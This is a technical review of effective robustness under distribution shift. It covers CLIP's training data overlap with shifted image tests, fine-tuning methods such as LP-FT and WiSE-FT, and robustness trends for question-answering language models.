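Shi's team concludes that zero-shot CLIP models have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers. On this view, CLIP's apparent gain came from using ImageNet as the only reference test. Effective robustness is supposed to separate resistance to a shift from ordinary accuracy, and ImageNet alone measures CLIP's ordinary accuracy poorly. If changing the reference test can overturn the result, the original comparison is weak evidence about whether CLIP's training makes a model resistant to shifts in general.

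The opposing view is that the new calculation changes the accuracy expected of CLIP but not the accuracy it achieves. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, list results for a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet and a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M:

| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.2% | 62.9% |
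| ImageNetV2 | 65.6% | 55.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 39.8% | 73.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.6% | 49.4% |
| ObjectNet | 36.6% | 43.9% |

CLIP is the better choice for classifying drawings, whatever its effective robustness, because its broad training data raised its accuracy on both web images and drawings. The ResNet is better for photographs like those in ImageNetV2.

It is fair to call the gain an artefact if the claim is that CLIP resists shifts better than its accuracy on familiar images would suggest, but its higher accuracy on drawings is real. In practice, it matters whether that accuracy would carry over to images unlike anything in the training data. Adding more reference tests can't settle this if the shifted tests also resemble CLIP's training data.

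### Removing the closest images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined this second doubt by searching LAION for images like those in the shifted tests. They compared images by the cosine similarity of their vectors from a CLIP image encoder. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 1,553 of the 50,889 images in their copy of ImageNet-Sketch (about 3%), while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 18.

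Accuracy also rose with similarity. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified about 35% of the sketches whose closest LAION image had a similarity of 0.38, and 69% of those with near-copies in LAION. This correlation alone doesn't show that the similar images helped, because unusual sketches may be harder to recognise anyway.

To test for a causal effect, the team removed similar images and retrained CLIP:

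1. They started with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without most of its duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images.
2. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one.
4. They trained a new CLIP model on the remaining images.

After this pruning, the closest training image to each test image was no closer than the closest one in ImageNet's training set. Pruning against ImageNet-Sketch removed 8.3 million images and lowered accuracy on it from 50.2% to 44.8%. Pruning against ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million and lowered accuracy on it from 72.9% to 69.5%. Pruning against the other tests removed far fewer images and barely changed accuracy.

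The model trained without the images closest to ImageNet-Sketch scored 68.3% on ImageNet. At that accuracy, the line for ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The model scored about 31 points above the line, compared with about 36 before those images were removed, so they explained only a small part of the gain.

The result depends on similarity as measured by CLIP's own encoder, which may have missed some close matches. Distances from a larger encoder agreed well with the original ones, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 across six tests. A more important limitation is that the pruning removed individual images rather than whole styles. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the pruning removed similar dog sketches from the training data but could leave sketches of other animals. The team said that, for this reason, they weren't measuring CLIP's true OOD performance.

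### Removing whole styles

Several of the same researchers did the harder experiment a year later. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) separated natural images from renditions such as sketches, paintings and graphics, mainly by texture. An image counted as natural if it kept fine-grained texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified.

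They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest of LAION-200M. They set the classifiers to accept only clear cases, with 98% precision on validation images. This yielded about 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. The remaining images, almost two-thirds of the total, were too ambiguous to use. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

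The shifted tests also contained images of the wrong kind. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 ImageNet-R images, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. The team therefore also made cleaned versions of the tests.

They then trained CLIP models on different sets of about 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned tests, five with natural images and seven with renditions.

| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
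|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but left accuracy on natural images about the same. The comparison was repeated with training sets of 4 to 57 million images. At every size, models trained only on natural images were only about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as models trained on random LAION samples.

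The natural-only set lacks ambiguous images as well as renditions, and the missing ambiguous images could have caused some of the loss. But the set in the second row also lacks ambiguous images, and the model trained on it did slightly better on renditions than the one trained on the random sample, so clear renditions are enough to restore the accuracy. The team didn't match the object classes in the two collections, so differences in content could still explain part of the effect.

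Effective robustness followed the same pattern. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the natural-only models were much closer to the ImageNet line than models trained on ordinary LAION data. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the two kinds of CLIP model had similar effective robustness, so renditions can't explain CLIP's gain on photographs. The choice of reference test may matter more for photographs. When Shi's comparison used both reference tests, the OpenCLIP models were within 1.4 points of the plane on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

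### How both results can be true

Both sets of results can be correct because the earlier experiment left most of the renditions in place, though Mayilvahanan and colleagues present the later experiment as a direct challenge to it. When the team ran their new classifiers on the dataset pruned against all six tests, they found that at least 11 million clear renditions remained.

Many of the remaining LAION images were still fairly similar to the test images. In the dataset pruned against ImageNet-Sketch, about 8.9 million training images had a similarity of at least 90% of the cutoff for removal. ImageNet's training set had only about 131,000 such images. Pruning had made the closest match equally distant in both datasets, but LAION still had far more images just beyond that distance.

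CLIP therefore doesn't need to have seen a near-copy of a sketch to recognise it, but it benefits greatly from having seen many other drawings. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained small CLIP models on photographs plus different combinations of other styles, keeping the datasets comparable in size, and tested them on sketches of a fixed group of classes.

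| Styles in training besides photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 19.5% |
| Clipart, paintings and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same styles, plus sketches of unrelated classes | 36.9% |
| The same styles, plus sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on other styles closed a little over 40% of the gap between the first and last rows, even though the only sketches the model could have seen were strays among the photographs. Sketches of unrelated objects helped further. Kempf's team varied the range of styles separately from the size of the dataset, which provides the kind of evidence that Fang and colleagues' explanation of CLIP's robustness lacked. Results were similar with other sources of photographs and other image encoders.

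The benefit depended on which styles and classes the training data included. Varied training didn't help with Quickdraw, a collection of simple doodles, and the team attributes this to the doodles lacking features in common with the other styles. Including sketches of only some classes could also lower accuracy slightly. When the training sketches showed classes that were among the possible answers but not the ones tested, accuracy was 28.1%, compared with 30.1% for a model trained without sketches. The model may have learned to associate the sketch style with the classes it had seen in that style.

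Some of what CLIP learns transfers to a new style, but much less than its scores on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R suggest. Kempf's models gained more than ten points on sketches from other styles, and in the 2024 experiments, models that had seen more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' later paper describes OOD generalisation from web-scale data as an "illusion", which is too strong given these results.

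The many renditions in LAION also complicate Shi's result. The LAION reference test came from the same web data, so it probably contains drawings and paintings too. If so, accuracy on it partly measures skill with renditions, as ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch do. The plane's success in predicting accuracy on those two tests would then be further evidence that the tests are partly in-distribution for LAION models.

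### Finding a test that web data doesn't cover

Papers such as *CLIMP* still use the ImageNet-based tests to judge the OOD robustness of models trained on web data. Filtering the training data, as in the 2024 study, makes robustness claims easier to check, but it requires access to that data and new training runs. Training the 28 CLIP models in that study took about 8,000 GPU-hours.

Another option is to create images that are unlikely to exist on the web. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found web images with distortions like those in ImageNet-C, so it introduced six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third cuts it into bent vertical lines. Each distortion has five levels of intensity, and the model has to assign each image to one of 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair.

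To check that LAION-C's images were less familiar, the team measured their distance from LAION with FID, a statistic that compares the features of two image collections. The FID was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is, but it doesn't establish that web data contains no similar images.

In a laboratory experiment with 19 people and 11,400 trials, the best models roughly matched the best human on mosaics, vertical lines and glitch effects, though people beat every model when the vertical lines were strongest. On stickers, geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares, the best model did far better than the best person. Models trained on web data can therefore handle some distortions they have probably never seen, which is evidence that familiar test images don't explain all of their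 robustness.

Performance still fell sharply on some distortions. A large model pretrained on LAION-2B and fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 99.8% on undistorted images, 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on images with stickers. After further training on the six distortions, it reached 80.6% on mosaics and 67.4% on stickers. So the distorted images contained enough information for much higher accuracy, but the model hadn't learned to use it from web data and ImageNet.

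LAION-C is a synthetic test, and Taori and colleagues had found that robustness to synthetic corruptions only weakly predicted robustness to natural shifts. Li and colleagues also compared models by accuracy without calculating effective robustness, so part of the best models' advantage may come from higher accuracy on ordinary images.

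## How fine-tuning changes effective robustness

Most people who use a pretrained model want high accuracy on their own task, so they fine-tune it. The linear probe on CLIP showed that a model can lose much of its effective robustness this way, even when the encoder stays the same. Researchers have since tracked effective robustness during fine-tuning to see when the loss happens, and have tried several ways to prevent it.

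### The path on the plot

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues measured pretrained networks' accuracy after every pass through the fine-tuning data. The networks' effective robustness rose to a peak, then shrank as training converged, ending near zero on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. Networks trained from scratch roughly followed the baseline as their accuracy improved, with no significant effective robustness at any stage.

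OOD accuracy kept rising during fine-tuning while effective robustness faded, because the OOD accuracy predicted by the linear fit also rises with in-distribution accuracy. The fit for CIFAR-10.1 has a slope of 0.83 and an intercept of −0.47 on the logit scale, so it predicts 72.5% for a model with 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 87.8% for one with 95%. If a pretrained network scores 85% on CIFAR-10 and 76% on CIFAR-10.1 partway through fine-tuning, then finishes at 95% and 88%, its OOD accuracy rises by 12 points but its effective robustness falls from 3.5 points to 0.2. Stopping when effective robustness peaks would preserve it but give a model with lower accuracy on both test sets.

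Fine-tuning did not always eliminate effective robustness. One large network was pre-trained on JFT, Google's private collection of 300 million labelled images. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, it had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Andreassen and colleagues did not know why.

Peaks were generally higher for larger networks and for networks pretrained on larger and more varied datasets. When the team pretrained one architecture on random samples of JFT, the peak rose with sample size up to 32 million images, then levelled off, possibly because every network trained for the same number of steps. Taori and colleagues found no effect from training on samples of ImageNet, but they tested on the same task they trained on. Additional data seems to matter only when it comes from a different distribution than the task's training set. Networks that moved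 from a larger version of ImageNet to the narrower standard one before CIFAR-10 peaked about a point lower than networks that skipped the middle step. The smallest network pretrained on ImageNet alone was an exception to both trends, with an unexpectedly high peak.

Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images produced more effective robustness than fine-tuning on 5,000 easy or random ones, but final accuracy was lower than with random images. The learning rate, the loss function, and the choice between training all the weights and training only the last layer made little difference on these tests.

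Andreassen's team also tested a hypothesis that Mania and Sra had left open, that CLIP rises above the line because it makes different mistakes from ordinary models. Compared with standard ImageNet models, zero-shot CLIP and a JFT network stopped at peak effective robustness during fine-tuning were right unusually often on images that a more accurate model got wrong. No standard model could classify 4.8% of the ImageNet test images, but the JFT network got about a tenth of those right. The team looked through these 237 images and saw no pattern in them. After the network was fine-tuned to convergence, its mistakes resembled those of standard models.

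### Remedies that failed

Forgetting the pretraining data may not be why effective robustness fades during fine-tuning. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the training data kept its ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but its effective robustness was no higher.

They then kept the original 1,000-class output layer and mapped the CIFAR-10 labels onto ImageNet classes. That made no significant difference either. Finally, they tried gradually removing the easy images during training, and switching to hard images at the end. Further training on hard images raised effective robustness only by lowering ID accuracy.

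### How a new last layer distorts good features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) proposed a mechanism by which fine-tuning can harm robustness. Developers usually add a new last layer, or head, with random weights. Because the head is wrong early in training, full fine-tuning corrects the error partly by changing the pretrained features beneath it. These changes suit the training images, but images unlike them may keep their old features, which no longer match the head.

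A model with one feature and two inputs shows how this works. Its prediction is

v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂),

where v is the head and b₁ and b₂ define the feature. Suppose the right answer is always x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has found the perfect feature, b₁ = b₂ = 1. The correct head is then v = 1. The only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and the label 1.

Because x₂ is zero in training, fine-tuning never changes b₂. It changes v and b₁ together, and with very small steps b₁² − v² stays constant. The results depend on where the head starts:

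| Method | Final v | Final b₁ | Prediction for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 (correct answer: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, head starts at 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| Full fine-tuning, head starts at 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1.82 |
| Linear probe | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three fit the training example perfectly, but only the linear probe predicts the new input correctly. If fine-tuning then starts from the probe's head, it has no error left to correct and leaves the feature intact. Kumar and colleagues call this two-step method LP-FT, for linear probing then fine-tuning.

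Their theorem extends the argument to two-layer linear networks with many features. When the pretrained features are good and the shifted data vary in directions that the training data lack, the OOD error of full fine-tuning from a poor head stays above a lower bound throughout training, so early stopping can't bring it below that bound. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning has lower ID error than linear probing, which can't correct them.

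The team tested this on ten distribution shifts, using networks pretrained with CLIP or with methods that need no labels. The table gives accuracy on some of these shifts.

| Shift | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL, another set of photographs | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| Animal classes, with new species in the test | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
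| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Sketches to photographs, clipart and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Average of all ten shifts | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Average ID accuracy | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |

The linear probe beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts, all except CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the two test sets built to replicate the originals. The CIFAR-10.1 exception helps reconcile these results with those of Andreassen and colleagues, who compared the two methods directly on that dataset. All three of Kumar's CIFAR-10 models are within a point of the line Andreassen and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10.1, so the probe's much lower accuracy on that dataset is what its in-distribution accuracy predicts.

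Other measurements supported the mechanism. Choosing the stopping point and learning rate on the shifted data, which a developer normally couldn't do, raised full fine-tuning's average to only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the probe. On the animal images, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID examples only about an eighth further than those of OOD examples. LP-FT moved both less than a tenth as far as full fine-tuning did.

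A randomly initialized head can't fully explain the loss of OOD accuracy, because this loss also occurs in CLIP when fine-tuning starts from the good head that its text encoder supplies.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, started from CLIP's own head and let the damage happen, then partly undid it. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and then averages its weights with the zero-shot ones:

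θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁.

Here θ₀ is all the zero-shot weights and θ₁ is all the fine-tuned weights. The mixing coefficient α runs from 0, the zero-shot model, to 1, the fine-tuned model. The result is a single network of the original size, so running it takes no extra compute. Trying another α requires no new training.

The table shows results for OpenAI's largest CLIP model. The last two columns use Crabbé and colleagues' line for the five shifted tests and Andreassen and colleagues' line for ImageNetV2.

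| Model | ImageNet | Five shifted tests | Effective robustness, five tests | Effective robustness, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% | +38 | +5.8 |
| Linear probe | 85.2% | 72.6% | +26 | +0.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% | +21 | −0.1 |
| WiSE-FT with the linear probe, α = 0.5 | 83.7% | 75.9% | +32 | +2.8 |
| WiSE-FT with full fine-tuning, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% | +28 | +1.8 |

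As α goes from 0 to 1, the model's accuracy follows a curve on the plot that bulges up and to the right. The midpoint of a straight line between the zero-shot and fully fine-tuned models would be 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifted tests. WiSE-FT scores more than five points higher on both, and it is also more accurate than either original model on both.

Compared with full fine-tuning, WiSE-FT raises effective robustness by seven points and OOD accuracy by more than eight. Its effective robustness is still lower than the zero-shot model's, because its ImageNet accuracy is ten points higher, which raises the OOD accuracy predicted for it. A user would still choose WiSE-FT over the zero-shot model because it is more accurate on both ImageNet and OOD images.

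Wortsman and colleagues also found gains on six other shifts. With α = 0.5, accuracy under shift rose by at least 1.7 points (on CIFAR-10.1) and at most 23.2 points (on the YouTube frames), while accuracy on the reference test fell by at most 0.3 points. The method also improved two other image-text models, BASIC and ALIGN, and a network pretrained on JFT without captions. The best α varies with the shift, and finding it requires labelled data from the shifted distribution, but 0.5 was close to the best in most of their experiments.

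For a linear probe, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The zero-shot model tends to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, so the average tends to follow whichever model is more accurate on that kind of image. There is no such simple explanation when the whole network is fine-tuned. Averaging two networks trained from different random weights gives accuracy no better than chance. Fine-tuning seems to keep the model close enough to its starting point that the averaged networks still work, but the team did not settle exactly why.

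### Later methods

The loss of robustness from ordinary fine-tuning remains a problem. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls the drop in OOD and zero-shot performance severe, and proposes training that preserves the relative positions of CLIP's image and text vectors. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier robust methods lose OOD performance when training runs longer, and that its own method does not.

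Another approach, FLYP, fine-tunes with the contrastive loss that CLIP used in pretraining. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which extends the idea to adversarial attacks, describes FLYP as outperforming the standard classification loss.

Papers in this field often report only accuracy, but the results in *The Geometry of Robustness* can be used to check effective robustness for two of the methods. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same CLIP model, WiSE-FT raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.2 points and average accuracy on three shifted tests by 6.2 points. FLYP raised them by 1.3 and 4.2 points. Crabbé and colleagues' line predicts that the extra ImageNet accuracy would add only about 1.5 points under shift, so most of each gain under shift is higher effective robustness. The gain in effective robustness is much smaller on ImageNetV2, where WiSE-FT is 1.2 points above the line and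 FLYP is 0.9 above it, compared with 0.2 for ordinary fine-tuning and 6.4 for the zero-shot model.

The evidence is weaker for parameter-efficient tuning, which freezes most of the network and trains a small number of weights. LoRA, the best-known version, adds small trainable matrices to the frozen layers. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) notes that researchers have applied it to CLIP and to DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor. Freezing weights does not guarantee that a model stays robust. A linear probe freezes the entire encoder, yet it lost 12 of CLIP's 38 points on the five tests and nearly all of CLIP's gain on ImageNetV2. Showing that LoRA preserves robustness would therefore require comparing it with full fine-tuning at equal ID accuracy.

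### Spotting a robust model without shifted data

Wortsman and colleagues also found that ID accuracy is a poor guide to choosing fine-tuning settings. Two models fine-tuned with different learning rates differed by only 0.3 points in ImageNet accuracy, but by as much as eight points in accuracy under shift.

In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) looked for other measurements that could. One uses the Fourier transform, which breaks an image into wave patterns of different frequencies, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases carry most of the information about edges and shapes. The team moved the amplitudes of an ID test image step by step towards those of another image, leaving the phases unchanged. People can usually still recognise the original object at the end. The team measured how soon the model changed its answer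 and how erratically its predictions varied along the way.

The test covered 33 CLIP models made with WiSE-FT. Measures of this kind tracked the models' OOD accuracy much better than ID accuracy did. But the 33 models came from mixing only three pairs of networks, so they provide much less independent evidence than 33 separately trained models would.

The measures were less successful elsewhere. For CIFAR-10 networks with some weights removed in the standard way, ID accuracy explained accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 better than the Fourier measures did (average R² of 0.85, against 0.72 for the best of them). But under added random noise, ID accuracy explained very little (0.16). No measure was consistently best across models and shifts. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues stress that their results are correlations, so training a model to score well on one of these measures might not make it robust.

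### When labelled data is scarce

ImageNet has more than a thousand labelled images per class, and few real tasks have that many. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues tested robust fine-tuning with between one and about 13 ImageNet images per class, and with comparably small samples of camera-trap photos and of lymph-node slides that may contain tumour tissue.

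When only a few labelled ImageNet images were available, zero-shot CLIP, which uses none of them, was the most accurate option. Averaged over the sample sizes, it scored 67.9% on ImageNet and 57.4% under shift, while a new classifier trained on CLIP's features scored 50.8% and 27.5%. Zero-shot CLIP was a very poor choice on the other two tasks. On the tissue slides it was near chance, whereas DINO, an encoder pretrained on ImageNet without labels, reached 84.3% at the new hospital.

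With the full training sets, the methods also ranked differently from task to task. The table gives effective robustness first and relative robustness second. The baseline models here were pretrained only on ImageNet, and one of them is the comparison model for relative robustness.

| CLIP model | ImageNet | Camera traps | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | +30.3 / +10.8 | +8.5 / −23.2 | −14.6 / −28.5 |
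| LP-FT | +19.6 / +13.8 | −3.6 / −6.1 | +0.4 / +11.3 |
| Model soup (average of several fine-tuned models) | +11.0 / +4.3 | +3.2 / −4.8 | +5.9 / +9.5 |
| WiSE-FT | +22.2 / +16.4 | +4.0 / +4.8 | +2.9 / +14.2 |

Effective robustness can be misleading on its own. On camera traps, the zero-shot model is well above the line but 23 points less accurate than the comparison model. On the tissue slides, the line fits poorly (R² = 0.50), so relative robustness is the better guide.

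WiSE-FT with CLIP was the only method that improved both measures on all three tasks and at nearly every sample size. However, its success on the tissue slides is weak evidence about averaging, because Singh and colleagues report using α = 1 there, which in Wortsman and colleagues' formula leaves only the fine-tuned weights. That choice makes sense, since averaging in the weights of a zero-shot model that performs at chance would add nothing useful.

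### Which failures pretraining can prevent

The benefit of pretraining varies greatly between shifts. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry propose a general rule in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*: pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike any in its fine-tuning data, but it does not correct biases in that data.

They derived the rule from logistic regression, a linear classifier. Suppose the fine-tuning examples vary in only some of the possible directions, and the training loss has a minimum. Training from starting weights w₀ then ends at

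w = w_data + w₀⊥,

where w_data depends only on the fine-tuning data, and w₀⊥ is the part of the starting weights perpendicular to all the examples. Pretraining can affect only w₀⊥, which makes no difference to inputs that vary in the same directions as the training examples. If the fine-tuning data teach the classifier to treat grass as evidence of a cow, it will learn this from any starting point. On inputs with something new in them, w₀⊥ does affect the answer.

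This theorem doesn't apply to deep networks, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the rule on them by altering ImageNet in four ways. In two of the shifts, the test contained nothing new. One used a colour tint that matched the class during training but not in the test, and the other changed the class frequencies. The other two shifts introduced something unfamiliar, either a random tint or upside-down pictures. The team fine-tuned CLIP and a second pretrained model with the ordinary method, with LP-FT, and from a zero-shot head. The models had substantial effective robustness when the test contained something new and almost none when it didn't. Changing the strength of the biases didn't affect this result.

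Natural shifts mix the two situations. To separate them, the team trained a classifier to distinguish ImageNet images from those in a shifted test set, then used it to find the shifted images that looked like ImageNet images. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the 55 pretrained models had much more effective robustness on the unfamiliar images than on the familiar-looking ones. On ImageNetV2, they had very little on either. The team suggests that ImageNetV2's images are harder rather than different in kind, which would also explain why fine-tuned models so often lose their effective robustness on that dataset.

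If pretraining and bias correction solve different problems, combining them should help more than either alone. The team tried this on satellite images from later years, scoring each model by its accuracy in the worst region. They fine-tuned CLIP and then retrained its last layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. Each step raised effective robustness, and the two together raised it most. The two steps corrected mostly different images.

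Their last experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the task was to tell blond hair from other colours. In the dataset, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut and then fail on blond men. In place of OOD accuracy, they used accuracy on whichever of the four gender and hair-colour groups the model did worst on. By this measure, fine-tuning CLIP on the full dataset gave it very little effective robustness over models trained from scratch.

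The team then built a training set of 64 images, all of women. They took 32 portraits, edited each to change only the hair colour, and kept both versions, so nothing except hair colour could predict the label. CLIP fine-tuned on this set had high accuracy and high effective robustness, and it generalised to men better than models trained from scratch did. Models trained from scratch on edited pairs were also robust, but they needed many more images to reach similar accuracy. Balancing the four groups worked less well than editing the images.

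The experiment shows that a very small dataset can be enough when pretraining provides the variety. The case was favourable, though, because the researchers knew what the shortcut was and could edit the hair without changing anything else. A developer working with tissue slides or satellite images may not know which feature to change, or may be unable to change it without altering others.

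## What the same method shows about language models

The straight-line pattern and some of its exceptions appear in text as well as in images. A year before *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) rebuilt SQuAD, a popular reading test for language models, in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. Each example pairs a Wikipedia paragraph with a question whose answer is a stretch of words in the paragraph. The usual score, F1, measures word overlap between the model's answer and a correct one on a scale from 0 to 100.

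### Questions about other kinds of text

The team made four new test sets, one each from other Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched the passages to SQuAD's in length, and crowd workers wrote and answered the questions using the original interface and instructions. As far as possible, only the source of the text changed. The team then ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on each set. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 training examples to learn SQuAD's answer style.

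| New test set | Average drop for models (F1) | Drop for people (F1) | Slope of the line | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

Scores on the new Wikipedia questions closely matched scores on the old ones, so years of competition on the same test had not noticeably inflated the results. SQuAD scores still predicted scores on the other new sets well. The fit was better on the probit scale, where the R² for Amazon rose from 0.89 to 0.94.

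People were far above the line. They and the best model, XLNet, both scored 95.1 on SQuAD, but on the Amazon questions people scored 92.1 and XLNet 81.7. The models' losses therefore can't come only from questions that have no clear answer. Miller and colleagues also checked whether the new sets differed in answer types, sentence structure or the reasoning required, but these differences explained only a small part of the drop.

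A few models were above the line. The team tested entries from a competition in which models were trained on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. The best was well above the line on Reddit and Amazon, but many others gained little or nothing from the extra data.

### Fine-tuning, adapters and worked examples

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues tested whether the way developers adapt a language model affects its robustness. They evaluated more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. SQuAD was the reference test, and the shifted tests were 15 other datasets, including the four rebuilt ones and others with questions about medical articles, film plots and school textbooks.

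| Method | What it changes | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with a new layer that marks where the answer starts and ends | All weights | On the line, which these models define |
| Adapters, prefix tuning and LoRA | A small number of weights | No noticeable difference from training all the weights in the same way |
| RXF and FreeLB, which use adversarial training | All weights | On the line |
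| Prompt fine-tuning, where the model learns to write out the answer | Existing weights, with no new layer | Above the line, especially with few training examples |
| In-context learning, with one or four solved examples in the prompt | Nothing | Well above the line |
| Zero-shot use | Nothing | Well above the line |

The work on CLIP left open whether freezing most of a network preserves robustness. LoRA and adapters, which do freeze most of it, did not preserve robustness in these experiments. The amount of task data mattered more. When the team fine-tuned GPT-style models with prompts on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples, scores on SQuAD rose and effective robustness fell, much as it had for linear probes on CLIP.

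As with CLIP, higher effective robustness didn't always mean a higher score. The best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context model by more than ten points on SQuAD, and the two were about equal on the shifted tests. The fine-tuned model is therefore the better choice for SQuAD-like questions, but neither has much advantage on a mix of questions.

Architecture made no difference after full fine-tuning, but the models compared had different pretraining data, which could have hidden an effect. (Language models with different pretraining share a line once fine-tuned, as the next section discusses.) Size made little difference among fine-tuned versions of BERT and GPT-2.

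Results on some datasets differed from the average. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with text from web searches, zero-shot and in-context models lost their advantage, except for two large ones, GPT-J and OPT-175B. On DROP, which often requires arithmetic, fine-tuned models' scores rose slowly as their SQuAD scores increased to about 70, and quickly after that.

The objection that Shi's team raised about CLIP's reference test applies here too. Fine-tuned models have learned how long a SQuAD answer should be, while a zero-shot model may give the right answer in too many words and get a lower F1 score. SQuAD scores could then understate the zero-shot model's reading comprehension. Awadalla and colleagues used no other reference test, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain comes from this.

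### Why general language models need different axes

In both studies, SQuAD's training set determined what counted as in-distribution. A general language model has no equivalent, because people use it for tasks that nobody specified in advance.

Benchmarks can't easily fill the gap. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. It isn't a random sample of the pretraining text, so it doesn't measure ID performance. But the model may also have seen some of the questions during pretraining. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched public pretraining collections for benchmark questions and flagged 27.7% of MMLU's entries as contaminated in one of them, DCLM-baseline. For ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the share was 32.6%.

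Text held back from the pretraining collection is a true ID test, but researchers can't measure accuracy on it in the usual sense, so they use the loss instead. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers average the loss over many tokens, and lower is better. They can do the same for a benchmark question by giving the model the question and measuring its loss on the correct answer.

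### A curve between losses

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used losses to carry the method over from image classifiers. They put the loss on validation text on the horizontal axis and the loss on a benchmark, or on another collection of text, on the vertical axis. The points followed a shifted power law that earlier research had proposed:

L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

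Here L_x and L_y are one model's losses on the two datasets. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that any amount of training on the same pretraining data could reach, and K and κ set the height and curvature of the trend. After subtracting these minimum losses and taking logarithms, the law is a straight line:

ln(L_y − E_y) ≈ ln K + κ · ln(L_x − E_x).

Suppose E_x = 2, E_y = 2.5, K = 1.5 and κ = 0.8. A model with a validation loss of 3 should have a benchmark loss of 4.0. Cutting its validation loss to 2.5 should bring the benchmark loss down to about 3.36.

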